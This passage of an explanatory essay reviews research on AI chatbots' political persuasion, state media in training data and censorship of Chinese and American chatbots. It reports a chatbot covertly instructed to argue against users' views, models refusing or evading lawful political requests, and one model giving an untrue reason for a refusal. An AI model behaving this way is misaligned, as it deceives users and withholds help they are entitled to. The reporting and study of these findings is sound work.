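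*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people with a record of persuading others could do as well as several leading models. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. They also hired canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public. The best performers could win up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine.

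| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI was on average. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human.

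Participants in the last experiment could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 7 pence, and an AI increased it by 21 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which measured behaviour such as signing petitions, found that AI's effects on people's attitudes were uncorrelated with its effects on their actions. So a regime that used chatbots to make its citizens ten points more favourable towards it could not assume that they were any less likely to protest.

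### Why the machines won

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it was no more persuasive than they were, although by then the debaters had also spent eight hours practising against it and studying their old conversations. With these limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of factual claims correlated closely with how far participants' views moved.

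This shows that the AI's advantage came from producing more text faster. It is less certain that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the slower AI also wrote fewer words and gave people more time to think of objections. The 2025 experiments help here because they randomly varied the models' instructions. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, made it less persuasive than the basic instruction did.

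Chatbots could persuade people with false claims. In the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the most persuasive models became less accurate when instructed to use information. For one version of GPT-4o, the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. Inventing facts on purpose did not make the models more persuasive. But in the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. A government with a poor record could therefore still supply its chatbots with plenty of claims, and censorship would make those claims harder to check.

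Dario Amodei fears mass brainwashing by AI that has spent years gathering information about each person. So far, personal information has added very little to AI's persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's age, education, politics and explanation of their own view, and also tried training models to use these details. The average gain was less than half a point. An AI would know far more about someone after years of daily conversation, so the result doesn't rule out what Amodei describes, but evidence for it would have to come from elsewhere.

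Special training made more difference, at least for weaker models. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would persuade a participant most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, whereas they estimate that using ten times as much computing power to train a model adds only 1.6 points. The small model became as persuasive as a far larger commercial model that lacked the special training, so a state would not need the world's best AI to have a persuasive chatbot.

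These participants seem to have changed their preferences largely because they heard new facts, or claims they took to be facts. Such preferences may not last once people hear the other side's facts, so a regime would still have to keep the other side quiet.

### Why an everyday chatbot persuaded so few people

Researchers paid all these participants to take part, and a chatbot then steered them straight to a political issue. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that in real life people have to receive a message before they can accept it. In their experiments, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning, but that campaigns would find it much harder to reach large numbers of people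 with chatbots.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can change the views of people who use it for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and image features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After a month of ordinary use, they secretly changed the assistant's instructions for 1,422 of them. For the next eight weeks, it argued against each of these users' views on universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

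The others kept the normal assistant. At the end, just over 500 of them, chosen at random, had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is relevant to everyday questions about jobs and money.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the proposal had been on a ballot, the covert campaign would have changed support for it by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

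This result is compatible with AI beating champion debaters. The open conversation had a large effect here too, so AI does persuade people once a political conversation takes place. But such conversations are rare. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the people it was trying to persuade. After five weeks, two thirds of these people had not seen a mention. To create more openings, the researchers added an economic news story and a set of suggested questions to the app, but 40% of the people still never saw a mention.

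The rarity of the arguments explains only part of the tenfold gap. The assistant argued its side at least once to about half of those who completed the final survey. If these arguments had worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 SD. But Velez and colleagues estimate that people who received the argument moved by 0.068 SD, a fifth as much as people in the open conversation.

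One likely reason is that the covert arguments were short. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Another is that many people had heard the arguments weeks before the survey. Among people who had said something in the 24 hours before the survey that gave the assistant an opening to make the argument, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14 SD, though these people were not a random group and may have differed in other ways.

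A company could make its chatbot argue harder or more often, but users might notice. Even with these restrained instructions, people were slightly more likely to say the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

### How quickly the effects fade

Several teams have followed up with participants. Their results are easiest to compare as the share of the original effect that remained.

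| Study | Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, pilot | Social media and mental health | 3 weeks | 58% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Velez and colleagues, pilot | Social media and mental health | 9 weeks | 16% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British political issues | 5–10 months (median 10) | 14% |

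The pilot used the same assistant as the basic income experiment. For just over a week, it gave some users a one-sided case that social media is good for mental health whenever they raised the subject, which the researchers paid them to do. These users' views moved by 0.17 SD compared with those of users who got a balanced account. The effect had fallen to 0.10 SD three weeks later and to 0.03 SD after nine weeks, too small to distinguish from zero. The team had also planned to measure how long the covert effect on views about basic income lasted, but dropped the follow-up because that effect was so small.

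The debating study has the longest follow-up. In September 2026 the researchers got new answers from 2,782 of its participants. AI had originally moved these people by 12.9 points and humans by 7.3. By the follow-up, the AI effect had shrunk to 1.9 points and the human effect to 0.4, and the remaining human effect could easily have been zero. The extra generosity towards Save the Children had also vanished, or become too small to detect, after four and a half months.

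An effect of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale is small, but it came from a roughly 14-minute conversation that most participants had held the previous year. The effect also makes it less likely that participants had only been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

### What repeated conversations could add up to

Beth Barnes argued that an AI doesn't need to persuade people permanently, as long as they come back before the effect wears off. The experiments let us roughly estimate what regular visits might achieve.

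Suppose someone talks to a government chatbot once a month. Each conversation shifts her views by *d* points, and a share *r* of her accumulated shift remains by the next one. Her total shift is *d* + *rd* after the second conversation and *d* + *rd* + *r*²*d* after the third, and it approaches *d*/(1 − *r*) as the conversations continue. If 40% remains each month, as in the 2025 follow-up, the limit is 1.67*d*.

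With *d* at 10 points, she would be at 10 after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and would never get beyond 16.7. She would fall back below 7 before each new conversation. On these assumptions, ten years of monthly conversations would move her hardly more than three months of them, and most of the effect would be gone within weeks if the chatbot went offline.

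But the ten-month result doesn't fit a constant rate of decay. If only 40% of the effect survived each month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found 14%. Losing 18% a month would leave 14% after ten months, but it would also leave 82% after one month, about twice what the 2025 study found. The simplest explanation is that most of the effect fades within weeks and a small part fades much more slowly.

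If part of each shift lasts, repeated conversations could add up. Suppose that 14% of each shift never fades, and the rest fades fast enough to leave 40% of the total after a month. After a year of monthly conversations, the person would have moved by about 2.9*d* instead of 1.67*d*, and she would still be moving. If the slow-fading part instead halves every year, the total would eventually level off at about 5.4*d*. The long-run total depends mostly on how quickly the remaining shift fades after the first ten months, if it fades at all, which nobody has measured.

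The 14% is also uncertain, because the margin of error on the remaining 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original effect. Differences between the studies could explain some of the mismatch. The one-month figure comes from GPT-4o alone, while the ten-month figure comes from several models, most of them newer, all instructed to pack their messages with information.

A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes each conversation adds as much as the first. No experiment has tested this, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it as a question for future work. Later conversations probably add less. If *d* is 10, a total of 5.4*d* is 54 points, but someone who starts at 60 out of 100 can rise by only 40. Someone who has already heard 37 claims in favour of a policy will also find fewer of the claims in a second conversation new.

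The covert experiment gives some evidence that the effect doesn't build up with repeated exposure. Weekly surveys showed no growth in the effect over the eight weeks, and people whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard its case more than twice as often as others but were no more persuaded. These were passing mentions, though, and the effects of longer conversations might add up differently. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data on 770 Italians who talked to a chatbot about the same subject once a week for four weeks. But the study had no comparison group that didn't talk to a chatbot, and the models had instructions to point out fallacies in people's arguments, not to win them over to a particular side.

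### What an autocracy could do differently

Velez and colleagues' assistant had to wait for an opening and avoid suspicion because its users could leave. A government can require people to talk with a chatbot as part of a school course or to get a permit. It would not need to hide what it was doing, so the 0.36 SD effect of the open conversation may better indicate what it could achieve than the 0.034 SD effect of the covert campaign.

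This estimate may still be too high. The participants had volunteered, and Hackenburg and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a check on whether they were engaging with the task. People who are forced to talk to an AI can get bored and type whatever ends the conversation soonest. The issues were also ordinary policies on which people could change their minds without consequences. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects where opinions are already firm, as they probably are on whether one's own government deserves to rule.

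Citizens may also distrust the tool. An American experiment, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. The chatbot's country of origin seems to matter less. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), participants discussed either government surveillance or social media with a model described as American or Chinese, and the label did not affect how much it persuaded them. But the model behaved harmlessly, and the two countries were not in dispute over either subject. People whose own government has censored the news for decades have a more specific reason to be suspicious. The students in Haifeng Huang's study had received plenty of official political education without becoming more satisfied with the system.

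All the experiments on AI and political opinions described here whose researchers report who took part used people in democracies. The election experiments by David Rand and colleagues, described by Nature Asia, also took place in democracies: the United States, Canada and Poland. Chatbot experiments in China have covered politically safer subjects.

The most informative of these is a trial by Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*. It gave parents of girls in half of 180 school classes a chatbot that answered questions about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. Within two weeks, 7.1% of these parents had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others. But the chatbot had no clear effect on how willing parents said they were to vaccinate their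 daughters or how much confidence they had in the vaccine. Nearly three quarters had been willing from the start, so the chatbot probably helped some of them act on a view they already held.

The trial also shows that an institution can easily get people to use a chatbot. At least 81% of the parents in the chatbot group tried it, though they typically logged in once, for about three minutes. By contrast, Velez and colleagues needed eight weeks and two changes to their app to show 60% of their users a few sentences about basic income.

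*Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring persuasion. After 813 people in China talked to a chatbot based on the Chinese model DeepSeek, they had a better opinion of genetically modified food and were more willing to eat it. All of them talked to some version of the chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

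Neither study concerns support for the government. In an experiment without AI, Ric Neo of Nanyang Technological University showed some of 2,236 people misleadingly positive information about China's economy and air pollution, which increased their support for the government. A chatbot could supply much more of this kind of material, but nobody has published a test of whether that would work better.

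A government could also start shaping beliefs in school, as the textbook authors did. The experiments on political persuasion don't show how well this would work, because they tested adults who agreed to argue with a chatbot, and those adults may differ from children who have grown up with one as a tutor.

A regime's most important long-term advantage may be its power to silence the other side. Participants in Britain and America went back to newspapers, friends and rival politicians after their conversations, and no study has established whether the effects faded because people forgot the arguments or because they heard opposing ones. Censorship would slow the decay only if opposing arguments contribute to it. In that case, removing them would raise *r*, the share of the effect that survives each month. If *r* is 40%, the combined effect of monthly conversations levels off at 1.67 times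 the effect of one. If *r* is 80%, it levels off at five times, provided that each conversation still adds as much as the first.

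## How do states already shape what chatbots say?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told each chatbot which side to take. Governments can influence a chatbot's answers less directly. A language model learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the open web, and a state that controls its country's newspapers writes part of that web. This text can affect the models of any developer who collects it, including foreign developers, even if no official was thinking of AI. A state can also make rules for the companies that build the models. Rules let a government specify what it wants, but they bind only companies within its power.

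### State media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies of whether state-controlled text influences these models, five of them about China. The researchers began with about 730,000 Chinese news articles that they call "state-coordinated". Most were newspaper articles that followed a script from the central government, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

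They then searched CulturaX, a free collection of web pages for training language models, for pages that shared a lot of wording with these articles. Of its nearly 190 million Chinese-language pages, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the name, while pages about football or the weather matched at roughly the average rate.

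Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. Most of the wording had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer who blocked official sites would still collect it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted pages by web address instead of by wording, and found that state media outlets supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages in a similar collection.

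State media have a larger presence in languages with less text online. By Li and colleagues' count, state media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones. About three fifths of these state media pages came from outlets under government editorial control, and the rest from more independent ones. In English, state media supplied only 0.19% of pages in 2025. But controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The rise was sharp at the end of this period because independent publishers were blocking web crawlers, which left governments that publish for free with a larger share of the freely available news.

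AI companies rarely reveal what is in their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested what commercial models had memorised. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles, gave the models the first ten words of each and asked for the rest. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of these phrases, and did no better on phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. The articles, or copies of them, were therefore probably in the training data.

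To test whether the articles change a model's answers, the researchers used Llama 2, a Meta model that anyone can download and retrain, and that had been trained on little Chinese text. They gave each copy of it extra training on one of three sets of text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects and from similar dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They then compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's answers.

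After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets moved it in the same direction, but less. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages answered that it was, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that China was a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

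This is the only one of the six studies in which researchers changed the training text, so it provides the direct causal evidence. But propaganda concentrated at the end of a small model's training may have a stronger effect than the same articles mixed in with billions of other pages in a commercial model's training.

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, a commercial model, about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, then had nine research assistants pick the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75% of the time. On subjects unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as they would have by chance. Commercial models showed the same pattern when the researchers used questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese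 question-and-answer sites.

These comparisons show that the language of the question changes the answer, but the reason is inferred. People in China write most of the Chinese-language web, and if a majority of them sincerely support their government, their posts could produce some of the difference. This is less convincing as a full explanation because scripted news had a bigger effect than ordinary web pages in the Llama experiment. The 75% figure is the share of pairs in which the Chinese answer was friendlier, and it doesn't measure how much friendlier.

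The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press, the more chatbots tended to favor its government when answering in that language rather than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six results could be explained in other ways, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together.

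The researchers had tested models from 2023 and 2024, and one of them, Solomon Messing, has since repeated several of the studies on newer models. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models had also memorised far more of the state media phrases, though larger models tend to memorise more of everything. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave the most favourable answers about China in both languages.

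A chatbot can also draw on state media after training, when it searches the web. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues had models consult a country's state media before answering. The answers moved towards that country's claims, and the English-language articles, which governments write for foreigners, had the strongest effect. A government using this method wouldn't have to wait for companies to train new models.

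### China's rules for chatbots

China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so most people there use Chinese chatbots, and the government can command their developers directly. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that the country has separate rules for different kinds of AI service rather than a single AI law.

China's main rules for chatbots are still the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. They require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before releasing a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a company must assess its security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.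 Developers must also screen out illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it.

The register is growing quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 services at the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice about newly filed services, puts it at 1,245 by the end of October 2026. Another 955 apps that use a filed model have registered with local offices, and each must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

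A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), gives more detailed guidance. It took effect in November 2025 and, according to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions, is formally only a recommendation. It lists 31 kinds of risk and asks companies to keep at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and 2,000 test questions. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite earlier reports that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

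CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that companies rushing to release new models will follow the standards closely. But the regulator does check. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, describes a 2025 campaign. Afterwards, the regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had set stricter rules for collecting web text, and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic material.

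Since July 2026, China has also had rules for AI companions. According to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), companies may not design companions to replace users' social lives, control users psychologically or make them dependent. The rules exempt work assistants, educational tools and services that answer factual questions, unless these involve a continuing emotional relationship. The Chinese government evidently shares Beth Barnes's worry about the influence of AI companions, at least when private companies would hold it. A draft of the rules, which Baker Botts summarised, would also have required the companions' training data to align with core socialist values.

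### What Chinese chatbots refuse

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones, most of them from 2023. They used 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from human rights reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on social media. They asked almost every model each question 100 times.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison for his political writing, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. Such mistakes could be ordinary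 AI errors, which are more likely when a model's training data contains little about a person, but censorship may be the reason the data contains so little.

Training text does not seem to be the whole explanation, because if it were, the language of the question should matter most. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive topics, which Pan and Xu checked were available on Baidu's censored search engine. This suggests that the Chinese models were not simply bad at answering questions.

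ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one of the four to be released before the 2023 rules took effect. But it came from an academic project, which may have made it less cautious anyway. Pan and Xu stress that their study can't prove the rules caused the refusals. The rules are still the most likely main cause, since the regulator openly requires developers to restrict political content.

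Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked newer models for help with political activities rather than for facts. They wrote 216 requests involving lawful, peaceful activities and set matching versions in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government.

| Setting of the request | Refusals by four Chinese models | Refusals by four American models |
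|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

When the researchers asked the Chinese model Kimi for help with a petition in a Canadian city, it supplied a practical plan, but it directed them to official channels when they substituted Chinese cities. They changed nothing else, so the setting, rather than general timidity, must have caused the difference. The experiment can't show whether Kimi learned this behavior from regulators' tests, its training text or something else.

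The requests also varied in whether they involved organising other people and whether they supported the government. Chinese models refused 24% of pro-government requests that only expressed an opinion, but 54% of those that involved organising others. For anti-government requests, the figures were 42% and 66%. On average, organising raised refusals by about 27 percentage points, and opposing the government raised them by 15. When the activity had no political content, organising raised refusals by only 8 points.

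Chinese social media censors had the same priority when King and colleagues studied them. But the chatbots went further and refused 42% of critical requests that involved no organising. These refusals did not seem to come from mistaking criticism for mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, the three models that completed the task labelled 95% of these critical requests correctly, as not mobilising anyone.

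One explanation is that developers are cautious, because a forbidden answer could get them into trouble and an unnecessary refusal probably won't. Another is that training models to avoid other kinds of harm has made them more likely to refuse anything that looks sensitive. Liu and colleagues could not separate these explanations from the effects of training text.

Their broader comparison of Chinese and American models was less conclusive. It compared refusals of harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with refusals of non-political requests of similar severity. The Chinese models refused more often than the American ones, and the difference was about 18 points larger for political requests. But with only eight models, that gap could easily be chance. The experiments that changed one detail at a time are better evidence that politics matters.

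### Western chatbots and other countries' censorship

American models also treat some governments more gently than others. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, American models refused nearly a quarter of the requests about China but almost none about other countries or invented places. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found something similar for several other autocracies. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek in March 2026. It asked each in English, from an Australian internet address, to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places.

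On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the five places where people can criticise the authorities freely, and 34% of those about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of requests about the freer places and 59% of those about the other five, Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% and 30%, and GPT-5.2 refused 23% and 24%. Grok 4 Fast refused none. American companies presumably train on much of the same web text, so these differences suggest that the companies' own choices matter too.

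Some refusals mentioned foreign laws. Gemini 3 Pro refused to make a flyer about the King of Thailand on the grounds that it might violate the country's laws against insulting the monarchy. Other explanations were untrue. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, at times claiming that it didn't make such material about any political leader, but it made all five flyers requested against Donald Trump.

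Local laws can't explain all the refusals, because Claude Sonnet 4 also refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, which strongly protects free speech, compared with 7.5% for Chile, Japan, the UK and the US. The model may have learned to be cautious about anything connected with China, but the Board did not study how the models were built and could not determine the cause.

When the Board asked for yes-or-no opinions, the models were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. But they were less likely to agree that there were good reasons to join a protest against the more repressive ones, often because protesting there could be dangerous. This may be sensible advice for someone in Riyadh, but it could help keep people from protesting, even though it doesn't make anyone like the Saudi government.

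### Alignment methods as tools for censors

Alignment research is meant to make AI systems act on people's intentions and values. Ball and Hackemann argue that its methods work equally well for a censor, because nothing in them determines whose values the system follows. They describe three stages at which a censor could use these methods.

The first is to filter the training text. If a developer removes every page about a massacre, the model can't describe it unless someone supplies the information later. Filtering changes the model most deeply, but it is expensive because the developer has to retrain the model from scratch.

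After this initial training, developers usually teach the model which answers people prefer. Human raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that would score well. A government could choose loyal raters. Some companies use written principles instead, which a government could rewrite. The changes last unless further training undoes them.

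Finally, a company can give a finished chatbot hidden instructions or use separate software to block certain questions and answers. This is cheap and takes effect immediately, but it doesn't change what the model has learned.

Ball and Hackemann cite Chinese examples of the first two. Companies filter their training text with lists of forbidden keywords, and the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. In 2024 the internet regulator revealed plans for a chatbot that would follow political guidelines, including Xi's 14-point philosophy.

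Ball and Hackemann also give examples from democracies. The Trump administration has pressed American companies to remove instructions about diversity from their models. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot. Grok later promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Ball and Hackemann consider that episode deliberate, although the company blamed an unauthorised change.

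They don't want alignment research to stop, because it also prevents serious harm. They recommend competition between models, better audits and public education. The disagreement is over how much the research helps censors. Censors can already produce plenty of refusals with keyword lists and test questions, but they can't target them precisely. The software that King and colleagues examined in 2013 couldn't tell praise from criticism. Today's Chinese models can recognise which requests would mobilise people, but they also refuse many harmless complaints. Better alignment methods could make a model act on distinctions it can already recognise. A government could then allow complaints it finds useful, block attempts to organise, and slant the remaining answers too slightly for users to notice.

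### Why a chatbot is different from a blocked page

Censorship can be harder to notice in a chatbot than in a blocked newspaper, because the chatbot usually still gives an answer. When Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about internet censorship, it left out the Great Firewall and answered that the government managed the internet according to law. A reader who didn't already know about the firewall would miss the omission and think she had her answer.

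As Pan and Xu point out, well-informed people often ask sensitive questions just to test the system, so they lose little when it refuses. People who want basic facts lose more. Some users may come across censorship without asking about politics. For example, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because a slogan praising Mao Zedong is carved into rocks nearby.

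Chinese models sometimes avoid a political request without openly refusing it, for example by recommending official channels. This is harder to notice than an outright refusal, which could make people curious, as the sudden block on Instagram did. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the answers to political requests were evasions of this kind, compared with 2% in English. Researchers who count only refusals will therefore underestimate how much Chinese users are missing.

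Chatbot censorship is also more private. Other people can read a social media post until censors delete it, but only the user sees a chatbot's refusal, so people with the same complaint don't learn about one another from it. Chatbot censorship can also happen before anything is written, as when a chatbot refuses to help draft a petition. The user can still write the petition herself, but it takes more effort.

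A chatbot also conceals where its claims come from. A reader of the People's Daily knows that the Party publishes it and can discount what it prints. If a chatbot repeats the same claim in its own words, she may take it for a neutral summary. Waight and colleagues compare this to laundering. A slanted answer doesn't show people how powerful the state is, as compulsory political classes do, but it gives them less reason to be suspicious.

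These studies all measure what chatbots say, but not whether citizens come to believe it. The chatbots in the persuasion experiments argued for a position, whereas many of the answers in these studies only leave something out or use a friendlier tone. Any effect on beliefs also depends on how often people ask chatbots about politics and where they would otherwise have looked. A Chinese user who switches from Baidu's censored search engine to a censored chatbot may end up with much the same beliefs.

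Researchers could test this by repeating Chen and Yang's experiment with chatbots, giving some students an uncensored one and comparing their views with those of students who use a Chinese one. A student who would never visit a foreign newspaper's website might ask a chatbot about the events of 1989 while doing her homework, and an uncensored one would tell her. The government may therefore gain more from keeping students like her from learning about such events by accident than from any new loyalty that censored chatbots create.

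## Would rulers want to fix public opinion, and could they tell if they had?

In *Polarization by Design*, Nadav Kunievsky (2025) uses an economic model to work out where rulers would move public opinion if they could do so easily, and finds that a ruler without rivals would often prefer a divided public. The fear of lock-in depends on the opposite assumption, that rulers would want nearly everyone to support one set of values and would then keep them there.

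The model describes democracies, where a government needs majority support to carry out a policy. It is still useful for thinking about autocracies because it helps separate the effect of cheap persuasion from the effect of a monopoly on it.

### Why a ruler might prefer a divided public

The model has two possible policies, 0 and 1, and *p* is the share of the public that supports policy 1. Policy 1 takes effect if *p* is above one half, and policy 0 if it is below. At exactly one half, the ruling elite chooses, because it would need to win over only a handful of people. Circumstances determine which policy the elite wants in each period, and it can't be sure what it will want next. The elite gains *H* if it gets the policy it wants. Moving support by an amount *x* costs *c*(*x*), and large moves cost disproportionately more than small ones.

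Suppose *H* = 1 and *c*(*x*) = 25*x*². Moving opinion by 10 percentage points costs 25 × 0.1² = 0.25, and moving it by 20 points costs 1, as much as the policy is worth. An elite that thought only about the present would move opinion by up to 20 points to reach an even split, but would not try if it had to move opinion further.

An elite that plans ahead behaves differently, because it can save money by weakening support for a policy it currently favours. Suppose 60% of people support policy 1, which the elite wants today, but there is an even chance that it will want policy 0 in the next period. If it does nothing now, it has a 50% chance of having to pay 0.25 later to shift opinion, an expected cost of 0.125. If it lowers support to 55% today, it pays about 0.06 now and can expect to pay 0.03 later, a total of 0.09.

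Kunievsky proves that this pull persists over an unlimited number of periods. A single elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, and it moves faster as persuasion gets cheaper. (He calls this polarisation, but in the model it means only that people are evenly divided, not that they hate each other.)

Governments sometimes reverse their own policies. In December 2022 China abandoned its strict covid controls after nearly three years. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that official messages switched from a "people's war" against the virus to reassurance and self-care. The switch would have been harder if the government had permanently convinced everyone that the old policy was right.

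A ruler who knows what he will want in future has less reason to keep the public divided. But in the single-elite model he has no reason to seek unanimity either, because 51% support gets him everything that 99% would. Easy persuasion would entrench such a ruler, since the public would never oppose him for long. But it wouldn't fix the public's values, because he would change them whenever his own aims changed.

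### What changes when a rival can persuade people too

Kunievsky then adds a second elite that always wants the opposite policy. The two take turns in power, and only the one in power can move opinion. An even split in public opinion is now risky for the elite that governs first, because its successor can impose the opposite policy by shifting opinion only slightly.

In a game with two turns, the second elite will overturn a hostile majority only if doing so costs less than *H*. With the same costs as before, an elite that opposes policy 1 will not overturn a majority for it above 70%, and an elite that wants policy 1 will not build a majority for it when support is below 30%. Kunievsky calls the support levels at and beyond these cutoffs "semi-lock" regions.

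Suppose again that support for policy 1 is 60%, and that the first elite wants policy 1 today and has an even chance of wanting it next time. If it leaves opinion alone, its payoff is 1 today and 0 later. Raising support to 70% reduces today's payoff by 0.25, to 0.75, but brings an expected payoff of 0.5 later, so the push is worthwhile. The later payoff is only 0.5 in expectation because the push protects policy 1 rather than the elite's power to choose. If circumstances change and the elite wants policy 0 instead, the majority it built will help its rival.

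Starting from 55%, the same push would cost 0.56 and not be worth making. Starting from an even split, it is never worthwhile in the two-turn game, because reaching the cutoff costs exactly *H* and protects only one later turn. In this version, an elite can make an existing majority safe but has no reason to build a safe majority from an even split.

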